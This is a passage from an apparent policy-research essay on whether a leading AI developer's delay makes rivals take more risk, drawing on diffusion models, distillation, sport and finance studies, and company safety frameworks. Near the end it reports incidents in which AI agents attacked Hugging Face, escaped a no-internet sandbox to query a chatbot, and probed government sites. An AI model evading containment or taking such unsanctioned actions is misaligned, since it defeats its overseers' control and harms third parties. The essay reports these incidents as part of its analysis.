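Without the three-month delay, the leader would have advanced by four months. If the followers' results are independent, the delay cuts the chance that at least one of them gets beyond that level from 58% to 7%. Followers still gamble about as much in total, but they stop or succeed at lower levels of capability, so fewer of their successes are at untested levels. But the chance that some follower ends the four months ahead of the leader rises from 58% to 100%. Whether the delay makes the world safer depends on how much of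 the danger comes from reaching a new level of capability early and how much comes from a less careful developer being in the lead.

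## Whether delay narrows the spread of capability

In the model with three followers, a follower makes the same progress whether or not the leader stops, so each month of delay brings it a month closer to the leader. But real AI followers also learn from the leader's new methods and models, so they slow down when the leader stops producing them, and a three-month pause closes less than three months of the gap.

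### Where a follower's progress comes from

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives a follower's rate of progress as

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its speed depends on a, grows at rate γ as the follower installs more chips, and rises further as the follower's own models get better at helping with research, which φ measures. The rest is diffusion. Each month the follower absorbs a share δ of whatever gap remains, and diffusion stops once it draws level.

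A simpler version holds the follower's own research constant. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and gains 100 points every six months. The follower keeps pace by gaining 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower gains 41 points in the first three months, then 28, 19 and 12 in the next three quarters. It catches up after 12 months.

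When a follower is catching up with a halted leader, its own research supplies 20% of its progress at the start and about two-thirds after nine months. Copying a method that already works is more predictable than inventing one, so the follower comes to depend on its less predictable source of progress, even if it never decides to take more risk.

In Gan's full calibration, δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% is calculated from the equation, not measured, by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up. Both numbers rest on judgments in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week in the summer of 2026. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, the diffusion share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead, the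 low and high ends of the group's range.

Gan took three other inputs from the same example: 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at everything, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40% chance under strict safety rules. He himself chose the growth rate of compute and assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

The 4.4-month catch-up time for a follower with the leader's compute assumes no diffusion. It is shorter than the six-month lag because the follower retraces the leader's last six months of progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. If the follower also kept learning from the leader at the calibrated rate, the equation gives about 3.7 months. So if the leader pauses, its nearest rival would catch up in less than six months if it has similar compute, as OpenAI may have, and would take longer than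 six months if it mostly copies.

### Keeping the lead but losing time

A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose first place. If the leader in the simpler example drops to half speed, the follower gains on it, but diffusion weakens as the gap shrinks. The gap settles at about 37 points, where both move at the same speed.

But the leader's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 after a year, and keeps falling towards 6.8. If the leader wanted to stop completely after that first year, perhaps because a new model had alarmed it, it could stay stopped for only about two-thirds as long as it could have at the start. An early slowdown therefore leaves less time for a later one, as Stein-Perlman feared, even when the ranking never changes.

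The follower can overtake the leader only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research. In the full calibration, the follower's own research proceeds at 13% of the leader's top speed at the same capability and date. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, the leader could stay ahead by putting less than 1% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

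### Safety rules that raise the total risk

Keeping the lead is not the same as keeping the world safe, because the follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Gan compares several rules that the leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing:

- A *risk ceiling* slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger from the leader's AI below a limit.
- A *model lag* lets researchers use only models from some months earlier, much like the waiting period in Amodei's second essay.
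- A *compute floor* fixes the split of compute throughout, for example with 5% for capability research, 25% for safety and the rest for customers.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe. The first three columns assume that the danger from both countries ends when either finishes, for example because the winner can defend against the other's AI. The last column assumes that each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

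| Leader's policy | Total | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Compute floor | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

Without the follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the model lag would lower it to 68%. When the follower is racing, both raise the total chance of catastrophe.

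This is because the ceiling and the lag slow the leader most in the upper half of the capability scale, where three-quarters of the hazard lies. At full speed, the leader crosses that half in about three months and finishes before a follower six months behind can get far into it. Slowing the leader there gives the follower time to reach that half too, even though it knows less about safety than the leader. A compute floor spreads the delay more evenly across the scale.

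More delay can also raise the total chance of catastrophe when the type of rule stays the same. If the leader keeps safety research at its usual 5% of compute and puts 2.5% into capability research, the chance is 57%. If it cuts capability research to 0.85%, the lowest share that keeps it ahead until it finishes, the chance rises to 72%.

These results depend heavily on whether the winner can end the danger from the loser. If it can't, the ceiling and the lag are no worse than racing, but hardly better. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help more with safety. But it concedes that spending longer at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal models or train on their outputs.

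### How much followers learn from the leader

Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), examines whether developers with about a tenth of the frontier companies' compute can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for this:

- **Inventing better methods.** This probably favors the richer companies, because experiments need compute and they can pay more for researchers.
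- **Copying ideas.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But frontier companies copy ideas too, and they keep advancing while a follower trains its copy.
- **Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation.** The evidence is patchy, but Epoch AI thinks this could cut the compute needed several-fold.

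Epoch AI concludes that all this together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In a 2025 model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending together raise the frontier's effective compute 14-fold a year. By a rough calculation at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind, and a threefold saving in compute from distillation would shorten the gap by about five months.

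Epoch AI also observes that a shortage of compute pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while frontier companies may stick to proven recipes because a failed large training run costs them more. Followers in Cabral's models also gamble, but they do so because they are behind. A pause by the leader would bring a developer that is short of compute closer to first place without giving it more chips, so it might go on gambling.

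The clearest recent evidence on how capability spreads concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on the worked answers of three commercial models. It scored between 52% and 55% on a test of school-level maths problems, compared with 3% when it trained only on questions and final answers. On a harder maths test, the worked answers raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. A small model can apparently learn basic skills this way much more easily than advanced skills.

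Chinese developers have used distillation on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had counted 151 million exchanges in a single campaign linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case that involved its strongest models, Fable or Mythos.

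Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, go further in a joint advisory published in September 2026. They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say that it greatly shortens development. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

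Some evidence also counts against a large role for diffusion. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with their previous ones and with their best rivals. Developers improved most in the skills where they lagged. But for a given score by the previous model, the study found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. It should have if followers learn more when there is more to learn. Weak skills may just be easier to improve. If so, halting the leader would slow its followers less than Gan's calibration implies, and they would catch up in closer to six months than 12. The study is observational, however, and failing to find an effect doesn't rule one out.

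How quickly a leader's delay slows its followers also depends on what the leader delays. If it stops training but keeps selling its best model, followers can keep learning from that model for months. Holding back a new model immediately prevents followers from learning from its outputs, unless someone steals it, though the leader may still be advancing. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown across all American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

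The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation can't directly make a model better than the best existing one. This fits Gan's assumption that diffusion ends when the follower catches up. But if a follower obtained a model that could do AI research by itself, diffusion could help it overtake the leader, because the follower could use that model to build a better one without having paid to develop the generations in between.

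### Whether capabilities converge

Followers benefit as training gets cheaper, even if they don't copy the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify two consequences, one of which is the *access effect*: a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

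The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model over time. This helps every developer, so the one that spends the most keeps reaching new capabilities first. Large developers have also widened their lead by raising their spending faster than others, and may widen it further by keeping their best methods secret.

Both effects are visible in language models. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), progress at the frontier came mainly from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. A leader that pauses forgoes the performance effect until it trains a new model, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer.

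In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that capabilities will eventually converge even if the leader never pauses. They compare a developer whose training budget never changes with one whose budget grows 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Because returns to compute diminish, the difference in how well their models predict text first grows and then shrinks towards zero. Under the paper's formula, the difference peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years.

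The paper's data are mixed. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, models within a fixed price range came much closer to the best models. In a comparison by size, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. The paper also leaves open whether its argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data, since these can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

Some of the same researchers later showed that the answer depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that scores with an upper limit converge in the long run if the cheaper model also keeps improving exponentially. Scores without a limit converge only if they grow extremely slowly with compute, which in well-behaved cases means more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

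In chess, a program on a cheap phone and the best engine in the world can both beat any human, so their win rates against humans have converged, but the best engine may keep improving against other engines. Similarly, two coding models may become almost equally reliable at one-hour tasks while the gap between the longest tasks they can complete keeps growing.

For some dangers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, most of the harm may become possible once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level, whatever the leader does. Other dangers depend on relative ability, for example on whether attackers have better AI than defenders. The contest for first place also depends on relative ability, so followers may have just as much reason to take risks when their scores are close to the leader's.

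Long-run convergence is also weak evidence about the effect of a pause of a few months, because Fogelson and colleagues show that gaps can widen for years before they close. Recent figures show no clear narrowing. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for.

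### How many developers end up near the frontier

The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use also allow a rough estimate of which developers would catch up with the frontier during a pause. The table assumes that all frontier developers stop, that algorithms keep improving at the usual rate, and that how far a follower lags depends only on its budget.

| Follower's training budget, compared with the leader's | Catches up if its budget grows as fast as the leader's did | Catches up if its budget stays the same |
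|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 6 months | 12 months |
| A tenth | 10 months | 20 months |
| A thirtieth | 15 months | 30 months |

Followers would take longer to catch up if many of the new algorithms came from the companies that had stopped, and less time if they could distill those companies' models. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes open-model developers as far more numerous. A general pause might therefore bring only one or two more developers to the frontier in its first months, but could bring many later.

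A pause by one company has a much smaller effect on this number. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would soon move the frontier forward, so more distant developers would get only a few weeks closer to it, however long Anthropic waited. They might pass Anthropic, but they would still be behind OpenAI. A pause by all the leading American companies could let several Chinese developers catch up with the frontier.

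Having more developers at the frontier makes agreement harder, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it also raises the chance of disaster. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the effect on safety depends on the threat. More developers may help if many well-behaved systems can defend against a bad one, but if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer matters most.

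Even a general pause wouldn't increase the number of developers that can build AI of a given capability by a given date, and it might reduce that number because followers would have less to copy. But it would keep that capability at the frontier for longer, so developers that reached it would be competing for first place, whereas without the pause they would still be months behind.

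## What experiments and contests show about risk-taking from behind

Most of the claims so far rest on models, but researchers have also studied people competing for real prizes in online experiments, sport and fund management. People who are behind often take more risk than those who are ahead, but less consistently than many of the models predict. In the one experiment framed as an AI race, players responded more to what their rival had just done than to how far ahead or behind they were.

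### An experiment framed as an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and put each in charge of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's progress and previous choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won £2. Unsafe also paid almost 3p more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did.

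Only winners risked losing what they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' taste for risk in a separate gambling task would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at either level of risk, even though at 90% two players who always chose Unsafe would earn about 14p each on average, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose Safe. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64%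 of the time.

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The strongest was that players copied each other. In the two most detailed versions of the analysis, the coefficients on the rival's last move were 0.61 and 0.64. If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, that chance would be about 65% after the rival played Unsafe.

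Position had a weaker effect. In the version that accounts for first-round choices, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less when both players had just chosen Safe. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the version that leaves out first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and the p-value 0.113, so the result could be due to chance.

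The direction of the effect also depended on what the player had just done. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each further step behind.

| Choices in the previous round | Ignoring first-round choices | Taking account of them |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +27% | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +4% | +8% |
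| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −19% | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −22% | −19% |

So the title is too broad. Players who were behind chose Unsafe noticeably more often only after a round in which both players had been careful, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to repeat it if they were behind. The evidence that the effect of position differs after a player's own Unsafe move (p-values of 0.016 and 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the title. In a simpler analysis without these distinctions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because that was how they had got ahead.

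Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model that reproduces the broad differences between the risk levels. None of its four strategies depends on whether a player is ahead or behind. Two never change their choice, and the other two copy the rival's last move.

The evidence for copying has weaknesses too. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient on the rival's last move fell to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. This version may understate copying. Players were matched at random, so partners who behaved alike had probably reacted to each other. Each choice also depends on everything that came before it, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as cause and effect.

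### What a rival's caution could do

When a leader delays, its followers' relative position changes, and they also see the leader behave differently. The gambling models in earlier sections cover only the change in position. In the experiment, a single Safe move by the rival was associated with as large a drop in a player's odds of choosing Unsafe as being two or three steps better placed. A player can gain at most half a step per round on a rival, so gaining even two steps would take at least four rounds.

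If AI developers behaved like these players, a leader that openly slowed down for safety could make followers more careful almost at once, long before they had closed much of the gap. Through the same copying, a leader that visibly hurried would encourage others to hurry.

This experiment is limited evidence for two reasons. A Safe move still took a player forward, so nobody saw a leader stop. An Unsafe move gave a guaranteed step and a half, so players who chose it were cutting safety rather than gambling on how far they would move, and the experiment didn't test whether followers would turn to unpredictable research.

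The third reason is that losers faced no danger, so a player with no hope of winning could safely choose Unsafe for the extra pennies. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is 90%, the best of their four strategies is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind and so never risks a setback. But coming second doesn't protect an AI developer if the winner's disaster affects everyone.

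### How far behind the biggest gamblers are

In the model of the three followers, a follower takes more risk the further behind it is, but its risk-taking drops sharply when it gives up. Risk-taking in weightlifting rises and falls in a similar way.

Each weightlifter has six attempts and announces a weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the announcements of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's announcements at different ranks in the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes don't explain the results.

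Weightlifters took the most risk when they were fairly near the lead. The weights they announced rose from first place to sixth and then fell, and below about 17th place they were no higher than the leader's. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than when in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates put the difference at less than 1 kg. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so even the larger figure lowers it by only about two points.

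Genakos and Pagliero also looked at the gaps between athletes in kilograms, which are closer to what an AI leader would change by delaying. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close behind the competitor above and well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those far behind the competitor above and only just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less. Announcements were also higher when more than half of the field was within 10 kg of the athlete.

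This suggests that a short delay by the leader may not make its nearest rival more cautious. Weightlifters took the most risk when they were within reach of first place and had nobody close behind them, and a short delay could put a follower in the same position. Athletes became more cautious once they took the lead, and risk-taking differed more between first and second place than between any other neighbouring ranks. But for a delay to have that effect, it would have to be long enough for the follower to catch up with or pass the leader. If a general pause brought many developers near the frontier, the crowding could also encourage risk-taking.

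Among hedge funds, risk-taking doesn't decline at the bottom of the rankings. According to *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, the returns of a fund ranked last at mid-year are 0.2% more volatile in the second half, on average, than those of a fund ranked first. Funds in the bottom fifth account for most of this pattern. Hedge fund managers gamble largely with their clients' money, so they may be closer to the followers in the model whose gambles cost them nothing and who never give up. AI companies also spend investors' money, but a failed training run uses up chips and months that they can't easily replace.

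In basketball, trailing teams take more three-point shots, which are worth more but miss more often. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) found this in the 2007/08 season of the NBA, the top American men's league. The extra risk was a mistake in the vast majority of cases, because it improved a team's chance of winning only when the team was far behind.

Goldman and Rao explain in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* how a basketball team should treat variance, which is roughly twice as high for a three-point attempt as for a two-point attempt. Early in a game, a team should ignore variance and try to score as many points as possible on average. As time runs out, a trailing team should value variance more and more, and a leading team should avoid it.

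The teams that Grund and colleagues studied took extra risks when ordinary play would have served them better. If professionals with instant feedback make this mistake, AI developers could too, and a follower might keep taking extra risks after the leader's delay had made them unnecessary.

### Whether the follower or the leader changes

The best-known study of risk-taking from behind concerns mutual funds. New investors favor the funds with the highest returns in a calendar year, so a manager who is behind in June has much to gain from a lucky second half and less to lose from a bad one. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to raise their volatility in the second half more than funds that were ahead.

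According to a strategy+business account of the research, the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the data, when the business press paid more attention to rankings. The research compared losers and winners as groups, so it doesn't show whether the funds just behind the winners gambled more than those at the bottom.

Losing funds could also take more risk than winning ones because the winners cut theirs. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, model a contest with several funds and several periods. Every fund takes as much risk as it can until the last period, when the leader cuts its risk if its lead is large enough to protect. The other funds keep taking as much risk as they can, so they end up taking more than the leader without having increased their own. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier research on funds for neglecting how leaders respond,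 and report evidence from fund rankings that supports their account.

Other work on funds reaches different conclusions. In a model presented by the economist Suleyman Basak, funds can't bet on falling prices, and those ahead at mid-year choose more volatile portfolios than those behind. Basak cites several studies whose data fit this. In the hedge fund study, the best performers also increased their volatility, so risk-taking was highest at the top and bottom of the ranking.

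Outside finance, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* tested the prediction that professional teams take more risk when they are behind after the first of two stages. The results didn't support it. Taking more risk from behind is common, but it can't be assumed in every contest.

If Chen and colleagues are right, delay would barely change how much risk followers take, because they already take all they can. It would affect the leader more, because the leader has a reason to play safe only while its lead is comfortable. Stock-car racing offers some evidence that pressure from behind makes competitors reckless. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied crashes in the top American series from 1990 to 2003. They found that drivers crashed more often when rivals ranked just below them threatened to take their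 place. This effect was larger than that of having rivals just above them to overtake, and it was strongest when the rankings had become stable.

Leading weightlifters also did worse under pressure. At the same weight, an athlete was at least ten percentage points less likely to succeed when ranked first than when ranked sixth. Genakos and Pagliero doubt that tiredness explains this, because controlling for the weight already attempted barely changed the result.

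An AI leader that let its rivals catch up could therefore become more careless itself when it resumed development, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### What happens when competitors are level

Laboratory experiments on patent races vary the gap between competitors directly, but they measure how much people invest rather than how much risk they take. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known theory of research races with several stages. The theory mostly failed to predict how investment varied with the gap. Leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. Tied players invested more when closer to the finish, but the tie may not have been the reason, because players tended to invest more as they advanced whether or not they were tied.

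A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer pattern. Players made the most effort when tied, less when leading and least when following. They also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from knowledge that spilled over from their rival. This suggests that a follower that drew level during a pause would try harder, at least in a race where effort means spending. For an AI developer, trying harder could mean more capability research or more safety research, and neither experiment shows which.

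Evidence from Formula One suggests that competitors who can harm each other are more likely to do so when they are similar in status. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, analysed 732 races from 1970 to 2014, which included 506 collisions between two cars that put at least one of them out of the race. They counted two drivers as similar in status if both had beaten, and lost to, the same other drivers that season. Before any adjustments, the odds that a pair ever collided were more than ten times as high for the most similar pairs as for the least similar.

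Similar drivers also start near each other, which gives them more chances to collide. But the link between similarity and collisions remained after Piezunka and colleagues adjusted for starting positions, championship points and each pair's fixed traits. The link was clear only among the stronger drivers.

This fits the worry that a leader creates danger by letting a rival draw level, but the parallel is loose. Similarity of status mattered in addition to the gap in points, so it is not the same as a small capability gap. Drivers also collide because neither will give way on the track, whereas two AI laboratories can each train a model without getting in the other's way.

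### What carries over to AI developers

In these contests, a failed gamble usually hurts the gambler most, as when a lifter wastes an attempt or a basketball team loses a game. There is also some evidence on how people gamble when failure would hurt them badly, which is more relevant to AI.

The economists Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner compared risk-taking in men's and women's professional basketball (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking*, 2016). Men's teams took more risk near the end of a match when a gamble could win it, while women's teams took less. But men's teams didn't take more risk when failure would have knocked them out of the tournament. In Formula One, the link between drivers' similar status and collisions was clear only in safe weather. Piezunka and colleagues suggest that in dangerous conditions drivers care more about surviving and would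 damage their reputation by threatening another driver's life.

So competitors can restrain themselves when they believe that failure would be terrible for them. This would make a following AI developer more careful only if it believed in the danger. But the players in the AI race experiment knew the exact odds of losing everything and were no more careful when those odds were 90% than when they were 60%, though they had only a couple of pounds at stake.

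Harm to other people is a weaker deterrent. Managers of lagging mutual funds chase risky stocks even though this pushes up the prices of those stocks and distorts the market for everyone else, according to research described by Knowledge at Wharton. An AI follower that cuts back on safety also passes most of the danger on to others, so in this respect it is more like the fund manager than the weightlifter.

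Many of these contests also have a fixed end. The fund managers' year ends in December, and a weightlifter knows which attempt is the last. Deadlines encourage competitors who are behind to gamble, because they run out of time to catch up steadily. The AI race has no agreed end date, so a follower that expects it to last for years has less reason to gamble now than one that expects a permanent winner within months.

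None of these studies observed a leader choosing to wait, which is the largest gap in the evidence. In sport and finance, leads shrink because the leader has bad luck or performs badly, so rivals learn nothing about its intentions. An experiment could fill part of this gap by making some leaders stop for a few rounds, telling only half of their followers that the reason was safety, and letting followers choose between steady and unpredictable progress. Both players would have to lose their earnings in a disaster, whoever caused it.

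## How AI developers have responded to rivals' restraint

In 2026 several AI companies slowed down or promised to, and their rivals knew about it. These events make poor experiments, but they involve real developers with a great deal to lose. Some of these companies had already written down what they might do if a rival took fewer precautions than they did.

### Written rules for a careless rival

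A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when a model has them. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen take rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

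| Company | How rivals' models count (October 2025 wording) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
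| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if the catastrophe in question would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards in response to less careful rivals only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, and by April 2025 five other developers had adopted their own versions of it.

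The argument for such clauses is reasonable up to a point. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's cost money and may protect nobody. But every other company can then make the same argument. Suppose four developers block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. One of the four drops to 60%, reasoning that criminals will use the fifth model anyway. The remaining three can now cite two rivals with weaker safeguards, and may be losing customers to both.

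OpenAI set itself the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. In the example, 60% would meet the last condition, so that condition would slow the decline in protection but not prevent most of it.

These clauses matter for delay because they apply only when the careless rival's model is about as capable as the developer's own. While the leader is well ahead, it cannot use a follower's badly protected model as an excuse to cut safety. If the leader stops and the follower catches up, the leader and other developers with similarly capable models can use that excuse, although the follower is behaving exactly as before. In the theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose lead shrinks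 cuts safety in order to win. Under these clauses, it would do so because it thought its safeguards no longer did much good.

A company could easily misjudge how dangerous a rival's model is. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and a company knows far less about a rival's model. Criminals may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it hard to switch. Other dangers add up across models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one like it nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it.

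None of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote commits a company to tighten its safeguards when a rival does. Google DeepMind came closest in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A rival's restraint would then have been a reason for DeepMind to show more restraint itself. It removed the line that September, but still maintained that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them.

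Two of the six policies have been replaced or come under revision since the brief. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in 2026. OpenAI was still applying its framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. But it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may change or remove the clause.

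Williams and colleagues mention no case of a company using its clause. GLM-5.3, with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, looks like a model that could have prompted a company to do so in September 2026. The changes OpenAI announced between August and October moved towards stricter controls. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised some public acknowledgement if they lowered their safeguards on these grounds. The passages quoted from the other four companies contain no such promise, so one of them could let a rival's model influence its judgment without outsiders learning of it.

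### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Rivals may have heard rumours, but they had no public announcement to respond to during the pause.

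The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Other parts of the slowdown lasted longer. On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A permanent increase like that could slow a company more than a two-week pause, and would attract much less attention.

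By 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI had launched a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A suspicious competitor might have concluded that a company short of chips gives up little by pausing some of its training.

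The second pause was more visible. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It announced the pause on 25 September, and rivals therefore knew about it for six days before it ended. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout, so followers could keep learning from the outputs of its released models.

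OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

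We can't learn much from either pause about how rivals would interpret restraint by a leader that had a choice. A follower may mistake a voluntary pause for a technical problem, but here OpenAI did have a technical problem and had described it publicly. Rivals could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was in trouble without learning anything about how willing it was to give up some of its lead for safety.

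OpenAI was also, at best, level with Anthropic. Its pause brought other rivals hardly any closer to first place, because they still had to beat Anthropic.

### Agreement within a day

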